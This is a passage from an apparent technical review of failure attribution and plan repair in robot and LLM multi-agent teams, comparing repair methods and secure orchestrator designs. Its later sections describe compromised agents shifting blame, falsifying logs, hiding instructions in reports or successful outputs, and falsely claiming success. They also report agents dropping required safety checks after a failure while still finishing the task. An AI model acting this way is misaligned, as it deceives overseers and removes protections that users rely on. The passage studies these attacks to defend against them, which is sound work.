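| Deng and colleagues | Natural (Who&When) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Injected (Who&When Pro, 300 runs) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The results on injected errors look much better. According to *ReCast* (2026), the Who&When Pro benchmark was built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.9% exact-step accuracy on this benchmark with a small classifier that ranks the steps in a log by the words and characters they contain. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly saturated.

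But Duan and colleagues found the exact step in only 27.1% of natural failures on one benchmark and 37.5% on another. They had far fewer natural failures to train on, which explains some of the difference. This shortage can't explain why Deng and colleagues also did much worse on natural failures, since their method uses an existing model without training it on labelled failures.

The injected errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Always choosing the last step would be right in 49.4% of the Who&When Pro runs that Duan and colleagues used, but in only 2.3% and 0.8% of the natural failures. When they tested their classifier on agent systems absent from its training data, it scored 49.0%, no better than always choosing the last step. It still found 86.8% of injected errors when the content words were masked, which suggests that it relies partly on the form of an injected error rather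 than its meaning.

Experts don't always agree on the source of a failure. For *CUADebug* (2026), two annotators independently chose the same step in 85.8% of 204 failures by agents that operate a computer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with expert labels from several perspectives. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses a statistical method that returns a region of the log instead of a single step.

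A short list of likely steps is also more useful than a single guess to someone who can check them. On the natural failures, the classifier's first choice was the labelled step 37.5% of the time, but its top three choices included that step 77.8% of the time.

### Changing one step and running again

The definition of a decisive error suggests an experiment called counterfactual replay. An engineer restores the state just before the suspect step, replaces the action with a correct one, lets the run continue and sees whether the failure disappears.

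Many studies rely on judgement instead of running this experiment. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) did not have to make the change, and Liao and colleagues use a language model to assess what would probably have happened.

Replay is easy for the invoice. The engineer puts account A in the reader's record and reruns the later steps against a simulated bank, so no real money moves. One rerun is enough if ordinary code copies the account number from step to step.

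An LLM agent may act differently each time, so one successful rerun after correcting a step proves little. Suppose reruns from that step succeed 30% of the time without the correction and 70% with it. By the standard sample-size formula, the engineer needs about 24 reruns with the correction and 24 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Testing 30 suspect steps this way would take 1,440 partial runs, and one or two harmless steps would probably show a significant difference by chance. Narrowing the list to three steps first would reduce the number of test runs to 144.

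Replay can also miss the cause when a run has two independent faults, because correcting either one leaves the other in place. In 34 of 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second independent fault whose effects reached the failure. Zhang and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by assuming that the actions after the corrected step are also corrected, but a real rerun can't guarantee that. Testing every pair of steps in a 30-step run would involve 435 combinations.

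*LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes another approach, FAMAS, which reruns the failed task and ranks the actions using statistics across the runs. Liao and colleagues call it resource-intensive and left it out of their comparison because it requires the task's correct answer. This seriously limits its use for deployed teams, which often don't have a known answer.

### Excluding a sound member or keeping a bad one

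The group has to decide what to do with the suspect before it has proof. Let $q$ be the probability that the suspect is compromised, $C_e$ the cost of excluding a sound member and $C_k$ the cost of keeping a compromised one. Excluding the suspect is the cheaper choice on average when

$$q > \frac{C_e}{C_e + C_k}$$

If a person can enter the invoices for $50 and a compromised reader could cause a $20,000 loss, the team should stop using the reader once the chance that it is compromised reaches 0.25%. The threshold is much higher for a member that is hard to replace, such as the only truck with a driver in a platoon. Restricting a member, as the invoice team's safer modes do, requires less evidence than removing it because it does less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

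If a system automatically excludes the wrong agent, the group loses a sound member and keeps the faulty one. At 72.3% accuracy in naming the faulty agent, this would happen in more than a quarter of failures.

Excluding a sound member by mistake also leaves a voting group less protected against later false messages. If four trucks that exchange unsigned messages exclude a sound one, the remaining three are too few to tolerate the bad one. An attacker may therefore gain more from getting a sound member excluded than from staying hidden.

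### How a compromised member can shift the blame

A compromised member can lie when others ask about a failure. In the parcel example, truck 2 could claim that it delivered the parcels and that somebody must have removed them. If no other agent saw the delivery, the airplane could not check this claim.

A compromised member can also make a sound member appear to have caused the failure. A compromised reader could wait until the office updates the payer's software before changing account numbers, so that the update appears to be the cause. It could also write in the shared notes that the payer has been altering accounts. A language model that uses the notes to identify the faulty member might accept this claim, especially if it is detailed and confidently worded.

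The best protection against false logs is to compare inputs and outputs that were recorded by something other than the suspected member. For example, if the orchestrator stores each record as it arrives from the reader agent, the stored copy shows whether that agent sent account A, even if the agent's own log is false.

### What a signed log proves

An append-only log allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry usually contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. If each member also signs its entries with a secret key, others can check which key produced each signature.

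For the wrong payment, such a log could show that the reader's key signed a record with account B, and that the scheduler and the payer passed the number on unchanged. The reader could not deny this by editing the log, or forge an entry in the payer's name without the payer's key.

The signature doesn't prove that the record is true, as with a lead truck's signed orders. A log can also be incomplete, because the reader could change a shared file without recording it. The file system and the payment service should therefore log what the agents do, in a place the agents can't write to. The time in an entry is only the signer's claim unless an independent clock confirms it.

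A member that keeps its own log could write two versions, each with valid signatures and hashes, and show them to different readers. The readers can detect this by comparing the latest hash each has received.

The log should also keep a copy of the original invoice. Without it, the team could show that account B entered the plan with the reader's signature, but not whether the reader changed the account number or copied it correctly from a forged invoice.

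## Repairing the plan or making a new one

Once the group knows or suspects which member failed, it has to decide how much of the plan to change. In a warehouse, it can choose among four responses, from the smallest change to the largest:

- **Shift the timings.** Every robot keeps its tasks and their order, but some robots wait or hurry.
- **Let the robot repair its own part.** It takes extra steps, such as recharging, and then resumes the plan.
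- **Reassign its tasks.** Other robots take over the work it can't do, and the rest of the plan stays the same.
- **Replan everything.** A planner starts from the present state and may change any remaining task.

A small change disturbs fewer members, but it also fails more often, and the group then has to replan anyway. Suppose an attempt at repair costs $c_r$, replanning costs $c_n$, and the attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Trying repair first costs $c_r + (1-p)\,c_n$ on average, which is less than replanning at once when

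$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_n}$$

Trying a 2-second repair before a 10-second replan saves time on average if the repair works more than one time in five. This rule doesn't account for the quality of the plan, and a repaired plan may take longer to carry out than a new one.

### Shifting the timings

The least disruptive method, from *How to keep plan execution healthy?* by de Jonge, Roos and van den Herik, leaves the plan unchanged and corrects only how the members carry it out. Their example is a small airport with one runway, where aircraft B should land before aircraft A takes off. A headwind delays B while A taxis faster than expected, so the two would come too close. If A waits briefly on the taxiway, the plan still holds. Changing the plan can be much more disruptive. A new gate, for example, means informing the passengers and moving the ground crew.

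In this method each task can end in a few ways, such as early, normal or delayed, and the constraints rule out certain combinations, such as an early take-off with a late landing. The members then proceed as follows:

1. A member whose task has been disturbed works out how its later tasks will now end.
2. It informs the members whose tasks share a constraint with the affected ones.
3. If a forbidden combination lies ahead, the members take turns choosing corrections, such as waiting, that fit the choices already made.
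4. If a member finds no correction that fits, the previous member has to choose again.

De Jonge and colleagues tested this on random plans with five members, five tasks each and ten disturbances. Timing corrections solved many of the conflicts when there were few constraints, but hardly any when there were many. Members sent the most messages near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable plans, where the search has to try many combinations before it succeeds or gives up.

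This method works well when a warehouse robot is a minute late for the loading bay, because the next robot can just slow down. It can't replace a delivery that will never happen, so if a robot has stopped for good, the plan needs one of the larger changes.

### Letting the member repair itself

Repeating a failed action works if the cause was a passing error, but a robot with a broken arm could try to pick up the same parcel forever. In *Action Failure Recovery via Model-Based Diagnosis and Conformant Planning* (Micalizio, 2011), the robot therefore fixes the cause before it resumes its plan. It looks for a series of actions after which every suspected part works again, the failed action is possible again, and any earlier results that later actions need are still in place.

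The robot often can't tell which part is faulty, so Micalizio uses a conformant planner, which accepts a plan only if it works under every possible diagnosis. The planner starts from all the states the robot might be in and extends candidate plans one action at a time, dropping any plan whose next action would be impossible in one of those states. It returns a plan with the fewest actions among those that reach the goal from every possible starting state.

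The delivery robot stuck at the cabinet can still drive empty, whether its battery is low or its engine is too hot, so the planner finds this recovery:

1. Put the parcel back in the cabinet.
2. Drive to the parking area.
3. Recharge the battery.
4. Refill the coolant.
5. Drive back to the cabinet.
6. Load the parcel and resume the original plan.

One of the two repairs is unnecessary, but the robot doesn't know which. The requirement can also rule out a recovery that would have worked, because the planner finds no plan if the robot can't repair every suspected fault itself, even when the actual fault is easy to fix.

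Micalizio allows the robot to use only resources it already holds, such as the cabinet, so it doesn't have to negotiate with the others. The others can keep their plans but may have to wait. In the example, the robot keeps its claim on the cabinet while it recharges, so the second robot can't deliver its own parcel until the first has come back and left again.

If no recovery plan exists, the same planner looks for a way to release everything the robot holds. A robot with a jammed arm can't deliver its parcel, but it can drive to the parking area and free the cabinet, which can matter more to the group than the lost delivery.

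In simulations with two robots in an office building, Micalizio caused one fault in each of 40 plans. The faulty robot repaired itself in 18 cases, moved out of the way in 15, and stayed where it was in the other 7. With self-repair alone, it would have stayed where it was in 22 cases. These proportions depend on the mix of faults, which Micalizio set so that repairable ones were the most likely. Finding a plan took less than a second on average.

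### A definition that covers repair and replanning

To compare repair with replanning, researchers need to state both as versions of one problem. Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček (2012), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments*, define a multi-agent planning problem as

$$\Pi = (\mathcal{A}, s_0, S_g)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents, $s_0$ is the initial state and $S_g$ is the set of goal states. A state is a set of facts, such as "parcel 4 is at the bay". Each agent is defined by the actions it can perform. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which it adds to the state in place of any facts they contradict.

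A plan is a table with one row for each agent and one column for each step. The agents carry out the actions in a column together, and an agent with nothing to do has an empty action in its cell. The plan solves the problem if the agents can carry out every column in order and the last one leads to a goal state.

If the plan $\mathcal{P}$ fails at step $k$ and leaves the group in state $s_f$, the repair problem is

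$$\Sigma = (\Pi, \mathcal{P}, s_f, k)$$

Any plan that leads from $s_f$ to a goal state solves the repair problem, even one made from scratch. Komenda and his co-authors rank the solutions by how many cells differ from the old plan, so the smallest repair is the one that changes the fewest cells.

The definition keeps the same agents before and after the failure, which suits cases where a robot has dropped a parcel and can pick it up again. If a robot has permanently broken down, the planner has to remove its actions from $\mathcal{A}$ and find a replacement for every cell in its row that still contained work.

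### Return to the old plan, or finish what is possible first

Komenda and colleagues propose three repair algorithms, each using an ordinary multi-agent planner to fill in the missing part of the plan. Suppose a truck is supposed to take a parcel to an airport for a plane to collect, but the loading fails and the truck arrives empty.

*Back-on-track repair* makes a short plan from the current state to any state the old plan would have passed through, then follows the old plan from there. The truck drives back, loads the parcel and starts again. The planner has to match the whole state, so the plane must also be where the old plan expects it. Back-on-track repair finds a solution whenever replanning would, but in the worst case it keeps none of the old plan.

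*Lazy repair* keeps every remaining action that is still possible, skips the others, and plans only from the resulting state to the goal. The plane flies without the parcel, other parcels reach their destinations, and new actions at the end of the plan deliver the one left behind.

If something else goes wrong before the group reaches the new ending, *repeated lazy repair* discards that ending and makes another. In practice, the group can ignore failures until it has done everything it can, and then repair the plan once.

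Both lazy methods can lead to a state from which the goal can't be reached, so Komenda and his co-authors advise caution where actions are irreversible. If the office team continued with whatever was still possible, it would pay the three wrong accounts. *Domain-independent Repairing of Multiagent Plans* (Komenda, 2013) adds a fourth algorithm that tries keeping different combinations of the old plan's beginning and end.

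### How much communication repair saves

Repair is no faster than replanning in the worst case, according to a theoretical result that Komenda's group cites. The group was more interested in how much the agents have to communicate, since communication can be more limited than computing power. Underwater robots, for example, may have powerful computers but communicate mostly by sound.

In the main test, a logistics task, three agents (trucks and airplanes) handed parcels to each other. The simulator skipped an agent's action at random steps. The figures below are averages relative to replanning from scratch, with the range or best case in brackets.

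| Measure | Back-on-track | Repeated lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 59% (best 36%) | 43% (best 11%) |
| Planning time | 54% (best 34%) | 51% (best 12%) |
| Steps carried out | 96% (72% to 130%) | 81% (34% to 132%) |

Back-on-track repair might do better with another planner. The available planner couldn't search for several target states at once, so it had to search for each in turn. It also limited the tests to plans with at most two points of coordination, far fewer than a busy warehouse would have.

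The saving disappeared in three other tests:

- Three rovers worked separately until the end, when they shared a radio channel. Repair and replanning needed about the same number of messages.
- Satellites took pictures without any need to coordinate. Here repair used communication less efficiently than replanning.
- In the logistics task, the simulator removed one random fact from the state and added another, instead of skipping an action. Repair lost its advantage, and changing up to four facts made no further difference to the comparison.

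The last result makes sense because a skipped action leaves the group close to its old plan, while a random change can put a truck in another city. Repair therefore helps most when the members depend heavily on each other and the failure has not moved them far from the plan.

### Trying the small repair first

*Plan Recovery Process in Multi-agent Dynamic Environments* (Moreira and Ralha) combines several responses in a fixed order. The agent that notices a failure first tries to restore the missing conditions itself. If it can't, it asks the others for help. Each agent that can help replies with the number of actions it would need, without revealing what they are, and the offer with the fewest actions is chosen. If nobody can help, a coordinator replans from the current state.

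The 2,430 simulations covered three domains that differed in how much the agents depended on each other. The table gives the average number of times each response was used.

| Domain | Actions that affect or depend on other agents | Local repair | Request for help | Central replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 26–40% | 2.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistics | about 62% | 7.76 | 2.18 | 0.28 |
| Taxis | 100% | 8.5 | 3.78 | 2.43 |

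In Moreira and Ralha's tests, local repair was always enough when the agents depended little on one another. Moreira and Ralha did not run replanning on its own for the same failures, so the tests don't show how repair compares with replanning. The closest evidence is from a rover test by Komenda's group, in which the two methods needed about the same number of messages.

The table also helps in applying the decision rule above. Assuming every central replan followed a failed request for help, these requests succeeded about 87% of the time in logistics but only 36% in the taxi domain. Asking for help before replanning is therefore worthwhile in the taxi domain only if it uses less than about a third of the resources that replanning does.

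Neither study removes an agent permanently, and Moreira and Ralha leave that case to future work. *GLocal*, by Frasheri, Miloradović and colleagues, tests it in a simulation with ten robots and 50 to 150 tasks in an area 200 metres square. Up to seven robots break down completely.

In the hybrid method, robots regularly exchange updates with others in range, and the first to discover a broken robot offers the broken robot's tasks to the others one at a time. Each robot with the right equipment bids according to its distance from the task, and the nearest bidder gets it. If any task gets no bids, the robot that found the fault asks a central planner for a new plan covering all remaining work.

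With one or two breakdowns, calling the central planner every time gave the shortest missions, because its better plans made up for the time it took to compute them. As breakdowns increased, the hybrid method did best. With seven breakdowns and at least 100 tasks, calling the planner every time gave the longest missions. The robots stand still while the planner works, so this ranking depends on the planner's speed. With a faster planner, calling it every time would remain the best method at higher numbers of breakdowns.

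Central planning also needed the fewest messages between robots, and negotiation alone usually needed the most. Komenda and his co-authors found savings from repair in a different setup, where the agents replan by exchanging messages with each other, so a smaller planning problem means fewer messages. In GLocal, a central computer replans, while local repair requires a round of bids for every task.

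GLocal also leaves out any order between tasks. None of these experiments covers the hardest case, in which a member is permanently lost and others depend on its results.

### The warehouse with one robot down

In the warehouse, Robot 2 delivers one of its two parcels, loads the second and stops for good with a dead motor. To compare the options, assume the following:

- Robots 1 and 3 have each delivered one parcel. Their second parcels are still at the loading bay.
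- The aisle is straight, with the bay in the middle. Robot 1 is 1 minute's drive west of the bay, and its parcel belongs on a shelf at that spot. Robot 3 is 4 minutes east, and its parcel belongs there.
- Robot 2 has stopped 3 minutes east of the bay. Its parcel belongs 5 minutes east.
- Picking up or putting down a parcel takes 1 minute. Another robot can take the parcel off Robot 2 and can drive past it.
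- Each message goes to one receiver, and planning and communication take no time.

Without the failure, the last delivery would have taken place after 10 minutes.

One way to repair the plan is to give the stranded parcel to the nearest robot. Robot 3 is a minute away from Robot 2, so a rule like GLocal's would choose it. Robot 3 delivers its own parcel at 10 minutes, then collects the stranded one and delivers it at 15. If it collected the stranded parcel first, it would finish both deliveries at 16 minutes.

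One way to repair the plan is to give the extra delivery to the robot that can finish it earliest. Each robot bids the time at which it could finish. Robot 1 wins, although it is farther away, because its own delivery takes only 4 minutes. It then drives to Robot 2 and delivers the stranded parcel at 12 minutes.

With replanning, Robot 3 takes the stranded parcel immediately and delivers it at 5 minutes. Robot 1 delivers both parcels from the bay, the second at 11 minutes.

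| | Deliveries reassigned | Messages | Last delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, nearest robot | 1 | 3 | 15 min |
| Repair, earliest finish | 1 | 3 | 12 min |
| Replanning | 2 | 5 | 11 min |

To repair the plan, one robot requests a bid, receives it and announces the result. To make a new plan, Robot 3 reports the failure and its own position to a central planner. The planner asks Robot 1 for its position, gets an answer and sends each robot a new list.

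A better bidding rule saves 3 minutes here, and full replanning saves only 1 more. If the robots wait for the new plan, replanning is faster than bidding only if the planner finishes within that minute. A computer can plan three deliveries in much less time, so replanning would still be slightly faster. The warehouse's operators would have to weigh the time saved against the extra change to the plan, which could matter if, for example, a worker at the bay has already prepared a parcel for Robot 3.

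With $n$ working robots and $m$ stranded parcels, bidding on each parcel separately takes $3m(n-1)$ messages, while central replanning takes $3n-1$ however many parcels are stranded. For nine robots and five parcels, separate bidding takes 120 messages and central replanning takes 26. If the robots bid on all five parcels in one round, they need 24.

Both methods depend on knowing where the stranded parcel is. If the planner's records still place the parcel at the bay after it has moved, the planner will send a robot there for nothing.

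### Preparing for crashes in advance

A group can also prepare its repairs before it starts. In *Fault-Tolerant Offline Multi-Agent Path Planning*, Okumura and Tixeuil (2022) give each robot a main path, several backup paths and rules for switching between them. A robot that finds a crashed robot on a neighbouring square switches to the right backup without contacting anyone. The aim is for every working robot to reach its destination if at most $f$ robots crash, wherever and whenever they do.

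Their algorithm builds these plans in steps:

1. Find a collision-free path for each robot, assuming that nothing fails.
2. List every crash that could block another robot's path.
3. For each such crash, find a backup path that starts one square before the blockage and leads to the same destination.
4. Check whether other crashes could block the new path, add them to the list, and continue until it is empty.

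Finding backup paths is difficult because the robots don't all know about the same crashes. If Robot 1 sees that Robot 2 has crashed, it changes course, but Robot 3 may be too far away to have seen the crash. Robot 3's path must be safe whether or not Robot 1 has changed course. The number of cases grows quickly, and Okumura and Tixeuil prove that finding a complete set of paths is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case.

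The simplest alternative is to give every robot a path that shares no square with any other. A crashed robot then blocks no others, but robots may need long detours, and in a crowded space such paths may not exist. On grids with 10% of the squares blocked, the backup method solved more problems than separate paths did, and its routes were shorter when nothing crashed. However, planning became harder with more robots or more possible crashes, and the algorithm more often exceeded its 30-second limit or found no backup path. It can also fail when a solution exists, because it plans the paths one at a time.

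If all the warehouse robots have to pass through a single loading bay, a robot that crashes inside it blocks the others, and no algorithm can find a backup path. The warehouse needs a second bay or a way to tow the robot out.

The method also assumes that robots recognise a crash immediately and never mistake a slow robot for a crashed one. If a paused robot starts moving again, it may meet another robot on a backup path planned as if the paused robot were gone. The guarantee covers only the working robots' journeys, so somebody still has to reassign the crashed robot's parcel.

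### How teams of LLM agents replan

Many LLM orchestrators replan when the team stops making progress. *Magentic-One* (2024), an early example, has an orchestrator that directs specialised agents and keeps two records. The task ledger contains known facts, facts to look up, educated guesses and the plan. The progress ledger contains the orchestrator's answers to five questions at each step, including whether the team is making progress and which agent should act next.

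A counter tracks how long the team has been stuck. When the team has been stuck for too long, the orchestrator updates the facts and guesses, revises the plan and starts again. *Magentic-UI* (2025) adds a person to this loop. Its orchestrator can call for a new plan during any step, but the user has to approve that plan.

A stall counter catches an agent that returns nothing or keeps repeating itself. It would not catch the reader agent's three wrong account numbers, because the invoice team keeps making progress until it pays those accounts. In that case, a different alarm has to trigger replanning, such as a mismatch with the register of suppliers' accounts.

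The group must also decide which finished work to keep. If the reader crashes after 25 of the 40 invoices, the orchestrator can keep those records and give the other 15 invoices to another agent. If the reader produced some wrong values and nobody knows which ones, the new agent has to read all 40, even though the later steps of the plan can stay the same.

Recent methods aim to change only the broken part of the plan. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), the system selects the faulty steps, which may come before the step where the failure appeared, and a language model rewrites them without changing the surrounding text. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) includes five coded repair routines, which correct swapped arguments, reorder actions, remove redundant actions, delete steps after the goal is reached, or fill a gap between two valid parts of a plan. The gap-filling routine calls a conventional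 planner for the gap alone and replans from scratch only if no valid part remains. All five run in milliseconds without a language model, so trying them first takes little time or compute.

*Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of the savings. Its method selects the small part of a plan from which an error spreads and gives only that part to a language model for repair. The method recovered 62.5% of the 200 test cases, the highest rate among the practical methods tested. It used 1,389 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per successful recovery, compared with 10,333 when the model was given the complete plan. Both approaches repair an existing plan, so the result does not show how repair compares with planning from scratch.

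Replanning can also use what the agents have learned since making the first plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared agents' plans for web tasks with plans written by people, before and after one round of replanning. The share of steps that perfectly matched the human plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals with the new plans, probably because they had explored the websites before replanning. Keeping as much of the old plan as possible would also keep any wrong guesses about a website that the plan was based on.

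## Repairing a plan when the failure report may be false

The repair methods in the previous section rely on what members report, so an attacker who compromises one member can influence the new plan through its reports. For example, if a warehouse assigns each stranded parcel to the nearest robot, a compromised robot could get them all by claiming to be next to every parcel.

An orchestrator that replans with a language model is more vulnerable, because the model may also follow instructions hidden in the report. The orchestrator could avoid this by planning from the user's request alone and never changing the plan. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that fixed plans break too easily, since a withdrawn tool or a missing software component can stop the task even without an attack. Tests tend to hide this weakness. In AgentDojo, a popular benchmark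 for attacks on agents, only 6 of 97 tasks require changing the plan or the permissions.

Most existing defences don't repair the plan. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), nearly all the enforcement systems it covers respond to a violation by blocking the action, logging it or abandoning the task. One system replaces the offending tool call with a permitted one, but none produces a new section of the plan that obeys the safety rules and still leads to the goal.

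### How Kaer revises a plan

Mallick and colleagues designed Kaer to let agents trigger a new plan without letting them write it. Before a task starts, the user chooses the capabilities it may use, such as reading files or querying a database. A registry lists each agent's capabilities and the agents that may receive its output. Kaer then works as follows:

1. **Minimal first plan.** A language model, the planner, writes a short sequence of subtasks without trying to foresee every failure. The orchestrator accepts the plan only if each subtask uses capabilities that its agent offers and the user allows, and if outputs go only to permitted agents. A later subtask must also use every output except the last.
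2. **Least privilege.** Each agent reaches its tools through a gateway that blocks any capability its current subtask doesn't include. The agent receives its instruction and inputs but never sees the whole plan.
3. **Fixed failure reasons.** An agent that fails chooses one or more reasons from a list, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted". The list has 13 reasons, and an agent can report 12 of them. The gateway reports the other one, which is that the agent did not reply in time.
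4. **Limited repairs.** The planner receives the reasons, along with suggested repairs for each. It can run a subtask again, change its instruction, capabilities or agent, add or remove a subtask, or change which outputs a subtask receives. It can alter only the failed subtask and later ones.
5. **Policy check.** The orchestrator applies the repair to a copy of the plan and checks the result against the same rules as the first plan. If the repair needs a capability that the user did not allow, the orchestrator has to ask the user.

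The planner never receives text written by an agent, including the outputs of finished subtasks. An agent can leave progress notes, but the orchestrator returns them only to that agent, when it retries the same subtask.

If an agent reports a failure by selecting one or more of 12 fixed reasons, the report has at most $2^{12} - 1 = 4{,}095$ possible forms, and none of them can contain an account number, a file name or an instruction.

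### What the planner sees in the invoice team

Suppose an attacker controls the reader agent, which claims that it can't find the account numbers on three invoices.

| | Free-text report | Fixed report |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner receives | A description of the problem, a claim that the right numbers are in another file, and advice to use that file | "Information not found" and a list of suggested repairs |
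| What the planner decides | Whether to believe the claim and follow the advice | Whether to change the reader's instruction or capabilities, add a subtask that looks for the source, or use another agent |
| Source of the new account numbers | Possibly the attacker's file | A source that the planner chooses itself |

The attacker can still use the fixed report to claim a failure that never happened, but can't dictate how the planner responds.

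An honest reader also can't pass on useful details. For example, if it has discovered which database lists the suppliers' account numbers, it can't tell the planner. The planner has to work that out from the task and the registry, and it may fail.

### How many attacks Kaer blocks

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark, Cintra, with 14 tasks that each contain an obstacle the agents discover only while working. In one task, the team must extract data from 12 PDF invoices, but the usual document reader is broken. In the attack runs, the agent that reads files is malicious and pursues one of 14 goals, such as removing another agent from the plan or ending the task early. On each model, each system completed 820 attack runs and 70 runs without an attacker.

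Kaer was compared with two systems, Magentic-One and an earlier defence called ControlValve. As Mallick and colleagues describe it, ControlValve decides before a task starts which agents may act in which order, and a language model writes rules for the instructions they may receive. It can replan only within those limits, so it may reject an agent that later turns out to be necessary. Magentic-One replans without such checks.

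| System | Attacks blocked: GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tasks completed: GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 79.9% | 64.3% | 65.7% | 41.4% |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 75.7% | 76.3% | 72.3% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 78.7% | 54.3% | 34.3% | 54.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | 50.1% | 91.4% | 78.6% | 84.3% |

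With the two GPT models, Kaer blocked more attacks and completed more tasks than ControlValve. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was only slightly more secure and completed fewer tasks.

The two versions of Kaer differ only in the failure report, so comparing them gives the clearest measure of the fixed list's effect. The list cut successful attacks from 199 to 63 on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 194 to 98 on GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect was smaller on DeepSeek V4 Pro, where they fell from 227 to 165.

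The fixed list limits which tasks Kaer can complete. Kaer solved the same 8 of the 14 tasks on both GPT models and rarely completed the other six. Most of those six needed a detail that only an agent had discovered, such as the location of some data. Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads everything the agents write, completed far more tasks but blocked at most half the attacks.

These percentages should be read with some caution. The same team designed Kaer and the benchmark, and 14 tasks is a small sample. A run counts as blocked whenever the attacker misses its goal, even if the user gets no answer. The completion figures come only from runs without an attacker, so they don't measure how often a user would get the right result during an attack.

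### Attacks through successful work

Most of the attacks that still succeeded against Kaer on the GPT models did not involve a failure report. The malicious agent reported success and put its instruction in the output, and the next agent followed it. In other runs, it skipped its work and claimed to be done. This worked in 34% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, because Kaer does not read the output of a subtask reported as successful. Magentic-One reads every reply and caught all of these cases on that model.

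A false failure report could succeed when the attacker wanted to pass its subtask to another agent. If the malicious agent claimed to lack a capability, the planner often gave the work to an agent that had it, as it would after an honest report. Some of these successful attacks may therefore do little harm.

Mallick and colleagues also tested Kaer with the language-model output check mentioned earlier. If the model rejects an output, the planner receives only reasons from the fixed list, so an attacker who fools this check gains no new way to influence the planner.

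With the check, Kaer blocked 96.8% of attacks on both GPT models, compared with 86.6% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.0% on GPT-5.6 Terra without it, a gain of about 10 percentage points on each. The figures without the check are lower than the 92.3% and 88.0% in the table because they cover a different test. In the main test, the malicious agent could choose whether to report success or failure. The lower figures appear to come from a test in which it always reported success, which is harder for Kaer and is the only setting in which the team evaluated the check.

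The check would probably not catch the invoice team's three wrong account numbers, because it receives the task, the instruction, the inputs from earlier subtasks and the reader's output, but not the invoices that the reader opened with its own tools. The team would still need its protected register of suppliers' accounts.

### What Kaer takes for granted

Kaer's protection depends on a sound orchestrator, planner, registry and gateway, and on tools and language models that work correctly. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can ignore the policy checks.

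The gateway checks which tools an agent uses but not what it does with them. If the payer has permission to send money, Kaer won't stop it from paying the wrong account. Kaer also doesn't guarantee that any agent's output is correct.

Its plans are also strictly sequential. That suits the invoice team, where each agent waits for the one before it, but three warehouse robots would have to take turns.

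An attacker who knows the list of failure reasons can report the one most likely to lead to a repair that helps the attacker. For example, a compromised agent could keep reporting a missing input so that the planner gives it more of the other agents' results. The rules on who may receive each output limit what the agent can collect. Mallick and colleagues discuss this attack but do not measure how often it would work.

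Kaer's rules specify which capabilities a plan may use, but not which safety checks it must contain. If the subtask that checks account numbers fails, the planner could remove it and go straight to the payments, and the new plan could still satisfy the rules.

### When the agent drops a safety check

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied agents that skip a safety check after it fails. The failures in their study are real, so even a truthful report can lead to an unsafe plan. An attacker may only need to overload the service that performs the check, and doesn't have to control any agent.

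Ma and colleagues gave seven language models tasks with a required protection, such as backing up a file before changing it. When they made the protection service fail, agents dropped the protection after the failure in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when failures hit services at random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still finished the task, so a test of the final result would not have revealed the problem. The protection was also missing in 33.5% of runs where everything worked.

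Their defence, ARGUS, attaches the safety conditions to the action itself, so they still apply if the agent takes another route. For a payment, the conditions might be a match with the register and a valid approval. Suppose the usual register lookup fails and the payer proposes to check the account through a second approved service before paying:

1. ARGUS tries the plan on a copy of the current data. It rejects any plan that would act before the conditions hold, such as one that pays first and checks the account afterwards.
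2. If the plan passes, ARGUS issues an identifier that works only once and is tied to the data at that moment.
3. When the payer submits the identifier, ARGUS compares the current data with the earlier data. If anything relevant has changed, the payer has to submit the plan for approval again. Otherwise, ARGUS repeats the trial.
4. Just before each action, ARGUS checks the conditions once more. If one no longer holds, it stops the rest of the plan and reports which steps have already taken place.

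The checks must be repeated because an approved plan can become outdated before it runs, for example if someone corrects the amount on an invoice or a manager withdraws permission to pay. In one test by Ma and colleagues, changing a payment fee from 20 to 21 invalidated the approval, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit.

### What rechecking achieved

Four language models completed 576 runs with ARGUS and 288 without it. All 97 cases of lost protection occurred in the runs without it. A gate that checks every action should prevent such losses, so the result shows that the gate worked in these tests, not that a company could route every sensitive action through one. The guarantee also fails if the data can change between the final check and the action.

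Blocking unsafe actions often left the task unfinished. When the protection service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also gave it guidance on safe alternatives. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The agents carried out only 21 approved recovery plans in the whole experiment, so most of this improvement probably came from the guidance rather than from executing those plans.

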